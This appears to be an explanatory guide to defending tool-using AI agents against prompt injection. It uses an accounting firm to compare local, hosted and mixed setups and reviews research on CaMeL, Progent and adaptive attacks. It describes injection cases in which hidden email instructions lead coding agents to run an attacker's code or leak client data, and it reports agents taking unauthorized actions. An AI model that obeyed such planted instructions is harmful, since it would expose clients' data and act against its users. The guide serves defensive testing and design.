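Asking a person to approve each action is less safe than it seems, because people get used to clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

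The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also promoting an automated system to replace these requests, and that system blocked 89% of the same commands. But figures from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment. Users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. They probably rejected some of those plans over quality, not safety, but people seem to check a whole plan more carefully than a single command.

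The accounting firm's agent makes about 1,200 tool calls a day, too many for anyone to review carefully. If accountants approve only finished drafts, they have about 150 a day to review. One person reviewing them all would get through 50 before lunch, but 30 accountants would see about five each. They would also be more likely to notice a strange figure, because they know their own clients.

The research institute AI Now puts even less trust in human review. Its researchers showed that when a user asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to check untrusted software for security problems, hidden instructions could make the agents run an attacker's code. AI Now advises against any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. That would rule out many useful coding agents. The accounting agent doesn't need to run code, so the firm can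 follow that part of the advice without making the agent less useful.

### A reader without tools

The firm's agent has to use information from emails that might contain an attack. A simple precaution is to have a separate model read them. This model has no tools, so it can't open a client's file or send anything even if it's hijacked. It passes a summary to the main agent, which never receives the emails.

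OpenClaw recommends this design, but the summary can still contain the attack. If an email says that the firm must send last year's tax return to a new address, the reader agent may include that instruction in its summary. The main agent then receives the attacker's request from a source it may trust more than the email.

A form with fixed choices is much safer than a free-text summary. The reader could pick a topic from a list and enter a tax year, and the harness would reject anything else. An attacker could still make the reader pick the wrong topic, but couldn't use the form to pass on an instruction.

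The setup also has to isolate the reader agent. OpenClaw lets every agent message every other agent by default, so the operator has to restrict those messages. Handling each incoming Gmail message in its own session doesn't isolate the reader agent, because it keeps its usual tools and file access.

### CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL, a design published in 2025, goes further by fixing the agent's plan before any model reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. For the home-office question, the program might find the client's latest message, extract her question, open her file and save a reply. A separate program, the interpreter, runs the steps. When a step requires understanding an email, the interpreter gives the email to a model without tools and stores the answer as a value.

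The planner never reads the email, so hidden text can't add a step to the plan. But the text could still corrupt a value, for instance by making the reader extract the attacker's address as the client's. CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy uses these labels to allow or deny the call. The firm could require that the address on any reply come from its own client records. The interpreter would then reject an address taken from an email, even if it looked right.

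Progent is easier to add to an existing agent because it sits between the agent and its tools. It checks the name and details of each tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows (Shi, He and colleagues, *Progent*, 2025). A rule might let the agent save a draft only if it is addressed to one particular client.

A language model writes Progent's first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A planted instruction could cause that model to propose a dangerous permission, so a logic-checking program checks whether each change would allow anything new. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, while those that add any need approval. In tests on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks used in earlier comparisons, only 6% of changes needed approval.

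With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues got this result even though they approved every new permission automatically. When a person reviewed the permissions, no attacks succeeded.

CaMeL's protection had somewhat larger drawbacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. None of the kinds of attack it was built to stop succeeded. But CaMeL's developers found two ways information can leak despite its labels, one of which involves deliberately causing errors.

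Progent doesn't track where data came from, so it could approve a reply to the right client that contains another client's figures. Neither design prevents an injection from making the agent write something false, which is a serious gap for a firm that gives tax advice.

### How much work the agent can still do

These results depend heavily on the tasks. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it finds along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same defenses on 60 longer tasks that all require this. The agents also encountered legitimate instructions from outsiders, such as a website's request to log in before paying. The table shows the share of tasks agents completed when not under attack.

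| Model | No defense | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 0% | 7% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 0% | 25% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 0% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 10% | 0% | 3% | 12% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but prevented the agents from finishing any task, because its fixed plan couldn't respond to new information. Progent kept attack success below 2% but gradually blocked tools that the agents needed. DRIFT, which starts with a plan and checks later departures from it, did better. Three of the AgentDyn researchers also worked on DRIFT, so its better results need independent confirmation.

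Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which probably hurt designs that rely on a person to approve exceptions. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to choose a defense by its AgentDojo score.

The accounting firm's routine questions are much more predictable than these tasks. Answering a question about a home office takes the same steps each time, so someone can write the plan and the permissions in advance. An agent told to do whatever a client's email asks would be much harder to protect this way.

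### The June 2026 critique and a test on a small model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned that the evidence for CaMeL, Progent and similar designs came from static attacks, written before the defenses existed. Earlier defenses, which tried to recognize malicious text or train models to ignore it, had also looked strong on such tests. Adaptive attacks later succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of a group of twelve such defenses.

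Their abstract overstates the point by saying that all the newer designs had only static tests. As they acknowledge later in the paper, Progent's developers had tried attacks on the model that writes its rules, and these succeeded only about 0.5 to 4.2% of the time. But nobody had independently tested the whole group with adaptive attacks.

Narisetty and colleagues then ran their own test of Progent on a self-hosted agent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. They designed an attack that presented the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already authorized, to get the rule-writing model to permit it.

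| | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, special attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the attack succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the special attack, but that attack was fairly weak. It was written with knowledge of the defense, but it used a single template that the researchers did not revise after each failure. It succeeded less often than the standard attack, perhaps because its milder wording was less likely to persuade the agent. The office tasks, about a third of the test, were uninformative because no attack on them worked even without Progent. In the banking and messaging tasks alone, Progent lowered the average attack success rate from about 39% to 6%.

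The loss of useful work probably matters more to anyone running a small model. The agent completed 40% fewer tasks with Progent and needed about 15 times as many model calls. GPT-4o lost little on similar tasks, so a weak model may be worse at writing the rules, at working within them, or both. The firm could avoid much of this by writing the rules itself. When Shi and colleagues wrote rules by hand for another benchmark, no attacks succeeded.

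Enforcing rules outside the model still looks more promising than relying on the model to resist attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defenses for Qwen3-4B that mostly relied on training or on detecting suspicious text. On average, the strongest static attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time against these defenses, and the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time.

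Even a simple outside check can work well. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ways to stop a model from revealing secrets in its instructions. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed, but a program that checked the model's answers before users saw them let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The accounting firm could use a similar program to block any draft that contains another client's tax number. It would be less reliable for facts that have no fixed form, such as a client's divorce.

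### OpenClaw's advice on small models

OpenClaw tells users not to run small, weak or older models in agents that have tools or read untrusted inboxes. It recommends the best latest-generation model for any agent that can use tools or reach files and networks. Small models are usually fine for a personal assistant that has no tools and reads only trusted text.

The accounting firm's agent has tools and reads outsiders' email, so using a small local model would break this rule. The rule is a sensible default for people who won't test their own agents. But it depends on larger, more expensive models being more resistant to attack, and the evidence for that is mixed, even in the Arena results that OpenClaw cites.

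For people who have to use a small model anyway, OpenClaw recommends read-only tools, access to as few files as possible, strict allowlists and a sandbox for every session. It also recommends turning off web search, page fetching and the browser unless the operator tightly controls what the agent reads. These restrictions are good for a hosted model too. The firm could adopt most of them, since its agent needs to write only drafts and can use a saved copy of the tax guidance.

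### Splitting the work between local and hosted models

An operator can also use a local model for private records and a hosted one for harder reasoning. *PAPILLON* (2024) described an early version of this for single questions, in which a trusted but weaker local model queries a stronger, untrusted one. Combining models this way is harder for agents because each round of work produces new private data.

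How much data reaches the hosted model depends mainly on which model leads. *AgBench* (Han, Saikumar and colleagues, 2026) compared four arrangements on 60 tasks that contained 527 sensitive items, such as passwords and personal records. The local model was Qwen3.8-27B, and the cloud model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is itself open-weight, so the best hosted models might have completed more tasks. The table gives the results for running one task at a time on a computer with a high-end graphics card.

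| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Sensitive items sent to the cloud model | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model only | 35 of 60 | 0% | 7.0 minutes |
| Local model leads and asks for help | 44 of 60 | 22% | 6.8 minutes |
| Cloud model leads and delegates | 39 of 60 | 71% | 15.8 minutes |
| Cloud model only | 50 of 60 | 76% | 2.1 minutes |

Letting the cloud model lead was the worst choice for most purposes. It exposed almost as much data as using the cloud model alone, because the lead model needed the files and the results of each step to choose the next one. When the local model led, it finished some tasks without calling the cloud model. The number of tasks completed varied by up to six between repeat runs, so the differences in tasks completed are less certain than the difference in exposure.

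Letting the local model ask the cloud model for help cost more in cloud fees than using the cloud model for everything. The local model also performed poorly under heavy load. On its own, it completed only 12 of the 60 tasks when eight ran at once. An operator could limit this problem by queuing tasks.

Another approach hides private values from the hosted model. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a small model, Qwen3-4B, to replace them with labels. If a client has $1,234 in the bank and pays $1,000 in rent, the hosted model receives only BALANCE and RENT. It can still plan to subtract RENT from BALANCE, and software on the local machine then restores the real numbers and does the calculation.

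On three agent benchmarks, this method let through an average of 11 to 20% of the items it should have hidden. PAPILLON, in which a local model rewrites the whole request, let through 87 to 95% in the same tests. But hiding more data made the agent less useful. On airline customer-service tasks, its success rate fell from 85% with nothing hidden to 64% under the strictest privacy rules.

Most leaks happen because the local model doesn't recognize something as private. In a separate test by Yuan and colleagues, names remained visible in about 15% of the samples that contained them and credentials in 23%. The accounting firm already knows its clients' names, addresses and tax numbers, so an ordinary program can replace exact matches before a model looks for anything else.

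A hosted model can also write a program without seeing any of the data. *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?* (Radovič, Canini and Pejović, 2026) tests a design in which a larger model writes the program, which then runs on the user's device and queries a small local model with narrow questions about private content. The best of the three larger models tested completed 61% of ordinary tasks this way, compared with 81% when it could read the data at every step and 46% when its program had no local model to use.

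A local model with 2 billion parameters did about as well as one with 9 billion, although models that small couldn't complete any of the tasks on their own. Narrow questions seem to suit small models much better than running the whole agent, which is encouraging for firms with modest hardware. Radovič and colleagues measured task success but not resistance to attack. Like CaMeL, their design writes the program before untrusted content is read, but it doesn't label values or check each tool call.

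### What leaks between the two models

*PrivScope* (2026) treats every message to the hosted model as a point where private data may escape, because a local agent often includes background that the hosted model doesn't need. For example, when the accounting agent asks about a home office, it might mention that the client is a recently divorced dentist in a small town, which would be enough to identify her without her name.

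File names are easy to overlook, but a folder called "Smith divorce 2026" reveals something even if the agent never opens it. *SlotGuard* (2026) lists file paths, folder names and computer names among the details that can identify a person or organization. Error messages can also reveal such details. In the design that Radovič and colleagues tested, the device sends the hosted model a report whenever the program fails, and that report could include a file name or a value from the client's records.

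Asking a model to write a safe summary isn't enough. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents were generally good at recognizing passwords as sensitive. But when asked to prepare a public summary from support tickets, some included customer information they should have removed, sometimes even after recognizing it as private.

Attacks can also pass between the models in either direction. If the hosted model searches the web and reads a malicious page, its answer may contain instructions for the local agent, which has access to the client's file. The local agent should treat that answer as untrusted, even though it comes from a more capable model. In the other direction, instructions in a malicious email can get into a local model's summary and influence the hosted model's plan.

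Yuan and colleagues tested whether planted instructions could defeat their system for hiding sensitive content from the hosted model. The instructions caused at most 0.2% of that content to leak. The local model often failed to reject the best-designed attack, but software had already recorded the private values from the original request and kept replacing them. The attacks were fixed texts, tried mostly on puzzles and short questions, so the test doesn't show how well the system would withstand a determined attacker. It also measured only leaks to the hosted model, not harmful actions.

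### A mixed setup for the accounting firm

The firm could divide the home-office task as follows. The harness allows only the flows in this table, and the models can't contact one another directly.

| Component | What it receives | What it may do | Where its output goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail program | New emails | Match the sender to a client record | Reader |
| Reader (local model) | One email | Choose a topic and tax year from fixed lists, or "other" | Researcher and drafter; "other" goes to an accountant |
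| Researcher (hosted model) | The topic and tax year | Search public tax guidance | Drafter |
| Drafter (local model) | The topic, the tax year, the researcher's answer and one client's file | Read the file and write one draft | Checking program |
| Checking program | The draft | Set the recipient from the client record, remove links and images, and block other clients' tax numbers | Accountant |
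| Accountant | The draft and the original email | Edit and send the reply | Client |

A malicious email can hijack the reader, but the worst result is the wrong topic or tax year. A malicious web page can hijack the researcher, which has no client data to reveal. Its answer could then hijack the drafter, which has a client's file. But the drafter can't send anything, open another client's file or choose who receives the reply.

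False advice is the main remaining danger. A hijacked researcher could say that an expense is deductible when it isn't, and the drafter could repeat this in a convincing letter. The accountant should check the answer against the tax authority's page, which the harness can display beside the draft. This takes time, but a careful accountant would do it anyway to catch honest mistakes.

An attacker may also have taken over the client's mailbox, in which case a reply to the correct address would reach the attacker. The accountant should phone the client before sending anything more sensitive than general advice, such as a copy of a tax return.

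The setup can't handle every email, so unusual questions go to an accountant. The reader's short form also omits details that might affect the answer. If too many emails are labeled "other", the firm can add topics to the list, which is safer than letting the reader write free text.

The firm may not need the hosted model if a saved copy of the tax guidance answers most questions. An ordinary search program could then replace the researcher, and the agent would need no internet connection. A firm that prefers hosted models could use one for all three roles, with the same permissions. The provider would then see the clients' files, but a hijacked agent could do no more with them than a hijacked local one could.

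## Test the setup and choose

Permissions limit the damage only if they work, and the accounting firm can't learn from published results whether its own permissions work. It therefore has to attack its own setup before giving the agent real client files.

An organization should test the exact combination it plans to run: the same weights file, quantization, inference server, harness and permissions. Changing the harness alone can change the result. In *ClawSafety* (2026), attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time in one harness and 48.6% in another. *SkillHarm* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 was much easier to attack in the OpenCode harness than in Anthropic's Claude Code, while GPT-5.4 was harder to attack in OpenCode than in OpenAI's Codex. The spread was widest in a competition described in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026). Every team ran gpt-oss-20b,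 but attacks succeeded between 5.7% and 32.2% of the time, depending on the team's harness.

Compression can also change a model's behavior unpredictably. *AgentProv* (2026) detected a change in how a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B chose tools, but none in a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), a 4-bit Llama model complied with fewer harmful requests than its original, while two 4-bit Qwen models complied with slightly more than theirs.

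### Goals, injection points and success checks

The test copy needs made-up clients and a mail service that records messages instead of sending them. The tester then lists what an attacker would want and where the attacker could put text.

| Attacker's goal | Where the test text goes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Send a client's return to a stranger | Body of an email | Any tool call or draft with a recipient who isn't in the client record |
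| Reveal another client's figures | Document attached to an email | A dummy client's number in the draft |
| Get a link into the reply | Email signature | Any link in the finished draft |
| Make the firm miss a deadline | Long email thread | The deadline is absent from the summary |
| Give false tax advice | Saved guidance or a web page | An accountant judges the advice wrong |

The firm should report the success rate for each attack goal separately, because an average can hide how often the most harmful attacks succeed. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) broke down an average success rate of 57% and showed that both the rates and the potential harm varied widely between goals. The average gave the same weight to sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program.

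The wording of the accountant's request is also worth testing. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) tried two kinds of attack that stretched a task beyond the user's request. These almost never worked when the request set an explicit limit, such as updating only one field.

Success checks should examine tool calls and their effects, not the agent's account of what it did. The log should also record the calls the model attempted separately from those the harness allowed. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026), a program in front of the tools permitted only the calls a user's request required. Qwen2.5-7B attempted the attacker's call in 84% of attacked runs, and the program let 7.7% through. Counting only the completed attacks would have made the model look far more resistant than it was. All the attacks that got through were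 on one task, where the attacker wanted a false reading in a report the agent was allowed to write. The firm's equivalent is false tax advice, so the last row of the table needs an accountant's review.

Partial successes need a written definition before the test starts. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two judges scored the same 14,560 runs. They found similar rates of complete success (5.6% and 5.3%), but one found partial compliance in 2.0% of runs and the other in 7.3%.

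### A baseline without attacks

The firm should also run the same tasks without attacks and record how many the agent completes. This exposes models that look safe because they can't do the work, and it catches harmful mistakes that agents make without an attacker. Aljumaily and colleagues found that the smaller model they tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B, took an unauthorized action in 40% of attack-free runs when it had no defense. Their permission program stopped those actions, and the model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71%.

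*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that if an attack gets five answers per request, the tester should also make the unaltered request five times as a baseline. Otherwise, some apparent successes may be things the model would have done anyway.

Accountants should also record how long they take to correct each draft. The baseline should run at the load the agent will face in tax season, because the local model that Han and colleagues tested completed far fewer tasks when eight ran at once.

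### Why one attempt is too few

An attack that fails once may work later because a model's answers vary from run to run. In January 2025, CAISI showed that repeating each of five attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80% in tests using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Writing new attacks made a bigger difference. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. These figures are for an old model, but the pattern is similar for newer models.

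In 2026, Jain and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against attacker models. The attackers had up to 15 attempts per scenario and were given the target's earlier replies before each new attempt.

| Attempts allowed | Share of 945 contests the attacker had won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 9.0% |
| 15 | 11.4% |

A single-attempt test would have made all three models look almost perfect, and the attackers' success rate was still rising when the contests ended. Much of the increase seems to come from attackers learning from their failures. In a smaller experiment with the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and none when they couldn't.

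The targets started each attempt with no memory of the last one. When Jain and colleagues let them remember, attackers won 17 of 54 contests instead of 31. The accounting agent doesn't remember earlier emails, so it is in the weaker position.

The contests used no real tools and counted forbidden text in the answer, so the rates don't carry over to the firm. The rates also varied greatly by scenario, so an overall ranking would be a poor guide to which model suits a particular job. In one follow-up, Opus 4.6 revealed a previous user's password in 30 of 60 contests but never accepted a forged reviewer's score. Gemini revealed the password 3 times and accepted the forged score 26 times.

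A reasonable test for the firm has 25 scenarios, each with one static attack followed by up to 14 adaptive attempts. The attacker model should see every reply and tool call. It should vary its methods, because more than 90% of the techniques in the catalog that Damianakis and Psounis used worked at least once on Qwen3.6-35B. The firm should report the share of scenarios broken after 1, 5 and 15 attempts. The full test takes at most 375 runs, or about 12 hours at two minutes each. Damianakis and Psounis have released their attack software, so the firm's outside IT company wouldn't have to write the attacks.

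### What a clean result means

Suppose no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials. If each trial had a true success probability *p*, the chance of that clean result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 clean trials.

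The trials must be independent, but repeated attempts on the same scenario are not. If the firm makes six attempts on each of ten scenarios and none succeeds, it has ten independent trials rather than 60. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% for the share of scenarios that six attempts would break. To lower this bound, the firm would have to test more scenarios rather than make more attempts on the same ten.

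The bound also covers only attacks like the ones the firm tried. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's performance on a test's questions from its performance on the wider set of similar questions, but an attacker can try something outside both sets. Medicine has a similar problem with side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

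### Retest after every change

The firm should save its scenarios and rerun them whenever it changes the model, quantization, server, harness, standing instructions, tools or permissions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also calls for retesting after major updates to the documents a system draws on, which for the firm means each year's new tax guidance.

*RADE* (2026) recommends using a fixed set of tests alongside a fresh one, and offers a simple measure of change:

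*D* = Pr[ *g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*) ]

Here *g* is the type of outcome for request *x*, such as a draft, a refusal or a referral to an accountant. If 3 of 60 test emails get a different outcome after an update, *D* is 5%, and someone should look at those three, though the changes may be improvements. *D* doesn't count cases where the model still writes a draft but the advice in it is now wrong, so an accountant should read a sample too.

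A fix can work for one goal but not another. Jain and colleagues told models to distrust later additions that contradicted the main text. In their tests, this stopped attacks that used forged authority, but the models leaked the password as often as before.

Hosted models need a short monthly test even if the firm has changed nothing. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. This was a small manual check, and ordinary randomness could explain the difference, but a monthly run of ten scenarios takes little effort.

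### The accounting firm's decision

The firm has three realistic setups. In all three, the agent writes the draft, a program sets the recipient, and an accountant sends the reply.

- **Local:** one model in the office reads the email and the client's file, with saved tax guidance and no web access.
- **Hosted:** a hosted model does the same work with the same permissions. The harness's only outside connection for the model is to the provider.
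- **Mixed:** a local model reduces each email to a topic and tax year, a hosted model researches that topic, and a local model writes the draft.

Every number in the next two tables is an assumption, and the firm should replace each one with its own.

| Assumption | Local | Hosted | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that client data leaks from the provider | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Yearly chance that an intruder reads data on the model server | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
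| Determined attackers per year | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that each one hijacks the agent | 40% | 6% | 10% |
| Yearly running cost | $11,000 | $10,000 | $13,000 |

The first two rows are guesses, because there seem to be no good public figures for either. The 40% and 6% are close to what the full AutoPI search achieved against Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Haiku 5.5. Both are probably too high, because that attacker had unusual advantages. The 10% is a guess that allows for attacks in web pages or in documents already in a client's file. The mixed setup has a lower rate because of its restricted reader, which either of the other setups could also use.

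Running costs include staff time at $100 an hour. The local setup needs the 90 hours a year estimated earlier, plus $2,000 for hardware. The hosted setup needs 40 hours, plus $0.16 for each of 37,500 emails. The mixed setup needs 100 hours, $2,000 for hardware and $1,000 in fees.

The cost of an incident depends on whether anyone notices in time.

| Incident | Chance of missing it | Cost if caught | Cost if missed | Average cost |
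|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks from the provider or server | 50% | $200,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Attacker changes a draft | 20% | $500 | $20,000 | $4,400 |

The average cost of a draft is 0.8 × $500 + 0.2 × $20,000 = $4,400. Four attackers a year, each with a 40% chance of success, would therefore give the local setup an expected annual cost of 4 × 0.40 × $4,400 = $7,040.

| Expected yearly cost | Local | Hosted | Mixed |
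|---|---|---|---|
| Leak from the provider | $0 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Server compromise | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Hijacking | $7,040 | $1,056 | $1,760 |
| Running cost | $11,000 | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| **Total** | **$20,040** | **$15,056** | **$16,760** |

Hosted is cheapest, but only about $1,700 cheaper than mixed, a difference far too small to trust given the guesses behind it. Mixed has the lowest security losses. It is more useful to work out how wrong each assumption would have to be to change the ranking.

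The hosted and mixed setups cost the same when *p* × $400,000 + $1,056 + $10,000 = $16,760, where *p* is the chance of a leak from the provider. This gives *p* = 1.4%. The same method gives the other break-even points by changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value used | Where the cheapest setup changes |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a leak from the provider | 1% | Mixed wins above 1.4% |
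| Average cost of a data leak | $400,000 | Mixed wins above about $740,000 |
| Chance that an attacker hijacks the local model | 40% | Local wins below about 12% |
| Determined attackers per year | 4 | Local wins below about 0.7 |

The 12% threshold is the only figure the firm can test a model against. Attackers broke 8.8% of scenarios on the SecPO version of Qwen3.6-27B, which would make local the cheapest choice, but the test was so small that the true rate could be above 12%. If the firm ran 25 scenarios of its own and attackers broke none, the upper bound on the true rate would be about 11%. That would be just low enough to favor local, provided real attackers were no better than those in the test.

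The cost of a leak is harder to estimate. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) uses an average US breach cost of $10.22 million to calculate how often a security team could afford a breach caused by a fully automated AI system. With the paper's most accurate hosted models, the team could afford one about every seven years. That figure of $10.22 million is probably much too high for a 40-person firm, but if it were right, hosted would become the most expensive setup at about $113,000 a year, compared with $66,000 for mixed and $69,000 for local.

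The table leaves out draft quality and permission to send mail, which could matter more than anything in it. If accountants needed ten extra seconds to correct each of the local model's drafts, the firm would lose 104 hours a year, or about $10,400. If the agent could send its own replies and each hijacking cost $50,000 because nobody could stop the message, the hosted setup would cost $26,000 a year, more than a local agent that can only write drafts.

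The firm should choose the hosted setup, ask for zero data retention, and strictly limit the agent's permissions. It should switch to the mixed setup if it can't get acceptable retention terms, and to the local setup if a local model passes the 25-scenario test and writes drafts that are just as good. If a client contract or professional rule forbids sending files to a provider, the firm can't use the hosted setup, regardless of cost.

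### Choosing in other cases

The same reasoning gives a rough guide for other organizations. "Acts alone" means the agent can send, pay, delete or publish without a person's approval.

| Data | Untrusted content | Power to act | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Little | Drafts only | Either, by cost and quality |
| Ordinary | Little | Acts alone | Whichever does the task more reliably, with an allowlist |
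| Ordinary | A lot | Drafts only | Hosted |
| Ordinary | A lot | Acts alone | Hosted, in a sandbox, with approval for anything irreversible |
| Sensitive | Little | Drafts only | Local, offline |
| Sensitive | Little | Acts alone | Local, with access only to internal systems |
| Sensitive | A lot | Drafts only | Hosted or mixed, after a calculation like the firm's |
| Sensitive | A lot | Acts alone | Neither |

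A local model is clearly the better choice for offline work on secret files. For example, a law firm might need to search 50,000 sealed documents for mentions of one contract. A local model can do this on a machine with no network connection, where an instruction hidden in a document could at worst spoil the results, which a lawyer will check. A stronger hosted model might find a few more mentions, but the firm may have no right to send the files out.

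A hosted model is clearly the better choice for a small team whose agent reads the web. For example, a three-person team that tracks competitors' prices has little to hide from a provider and nobody to patch a server, and its agent reads strangers' text all day. The team still has to choose the model carefully. Dingeto and Leeney tested only hosted models, and attack success rates ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. Those rates are inflated because the researchers had selected scenarios using a weaker model, but the differences between models are still informative.

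Neither a local nor a hosted model should handle a payroll inbox where an agent reads emailed requests to change bank details and makes the changes alone. Even the most resistant model in the Arena was hijacked in 0.5% of attempts, and a criminal can send hundreds of emails. A convincing lie could also fool the agent without any injection. A web form that requires employees to log in would work better.

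Some mixed systems decide where to run each step while the agent is running. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes one that estimates how likely the local model is to fail and sends difficult steps to a cloud model, more readily if the action is risky. An operator with sensitive data should add a fixed rule about which documents must stay local, because the hardest steps may well involve the most private files.

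### When to reopen the decision

The accounting firm should put a date in the calendar to review its choice each year, and review it sooner if any of these happens:

- Someone adds a tool, turns on web access or lets the agent send mail.
- The provider changes its retention terms or retires the model.
- An urgent server patch takes more than a few days, twice in a year.
- A scenario that the agent used to pass fails after an update.
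- The log shows more than four serious injection attempts in a year.
- Details of the fake client turn up in a draft or anywhere outside the firm.
- Accountants send nearly every draft unchanged within seconds of opening it.
- Staff paste client files into some other chatbot because the approved agent is too slow or too weak.

The last of these is easy to miss because the agent's own logs will look normal. A firm that chose a local model for privacy could end up sending more client data to outside companies than it would have with a hosted one.
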